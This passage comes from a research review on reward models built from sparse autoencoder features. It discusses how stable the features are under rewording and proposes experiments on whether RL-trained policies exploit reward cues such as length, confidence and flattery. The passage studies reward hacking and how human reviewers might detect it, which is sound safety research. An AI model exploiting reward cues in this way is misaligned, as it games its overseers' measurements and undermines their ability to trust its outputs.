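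Rewording mostly removed features that were barely above the threshold. It removed 94% of those closest to the threshold, but only 0.6% of those furthest above it. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in larger models. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the active features, but never switched off the strongly active ones they had selected. Edits designed to change the features had much larger effects.

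Ordinary rewording may therefore have little effect on a SARM score, which depends most on strongly active features with large weights. Rewording is a bigger problem for someone looking for rare cues, because when a rare feature becomes less active during training, the policy may have dropped the cue or may only be phrasing it differently. Reviewers could check this by rewording some of the original policy's responses and measuring how much the feature changes. Huang and colleagues also made rare features 8.8 percentage points more stable by adding a training objective that keeps them above the cutoff when the wording changes.

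### The missing experiments

Nobody appears to have trained a policy by reinforcement learning against SARM, or any other reward computed from SAE features, and then measured the length, confidence, flattery and accuracy of its responses. Hahm and colleagues came closest, but they used best-of-N sampling and tested only one keyword. SparseRM only filtered the pairs a policy learned from.

It is also unknown whether removing a cue through features causes less substitution than removing it in other ways. To test this, researchers could set SARM's length-related weights to zero, apply a linear probe to a conventional reward model, and add a length penalty to a third model. They would then train policies against each reward from at least two starting models, tuning the three corrections to shorten responses by the same amount, and compare how accuracy and other cues change.

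Researchers could adapt the design of Adebayo and colleagues to test whether features help people notice a cue that a policy has begun to exploit. They would plant a cue in the preference data, train a policy against the resulting SARM, and recruit two groups of reviewers who are not warned about the cue. One group would see the features that contributed most to the gain in reward, and the other would see only the policy's responses and their scores. The experiment would also measure how many harmless features the first group investigates.
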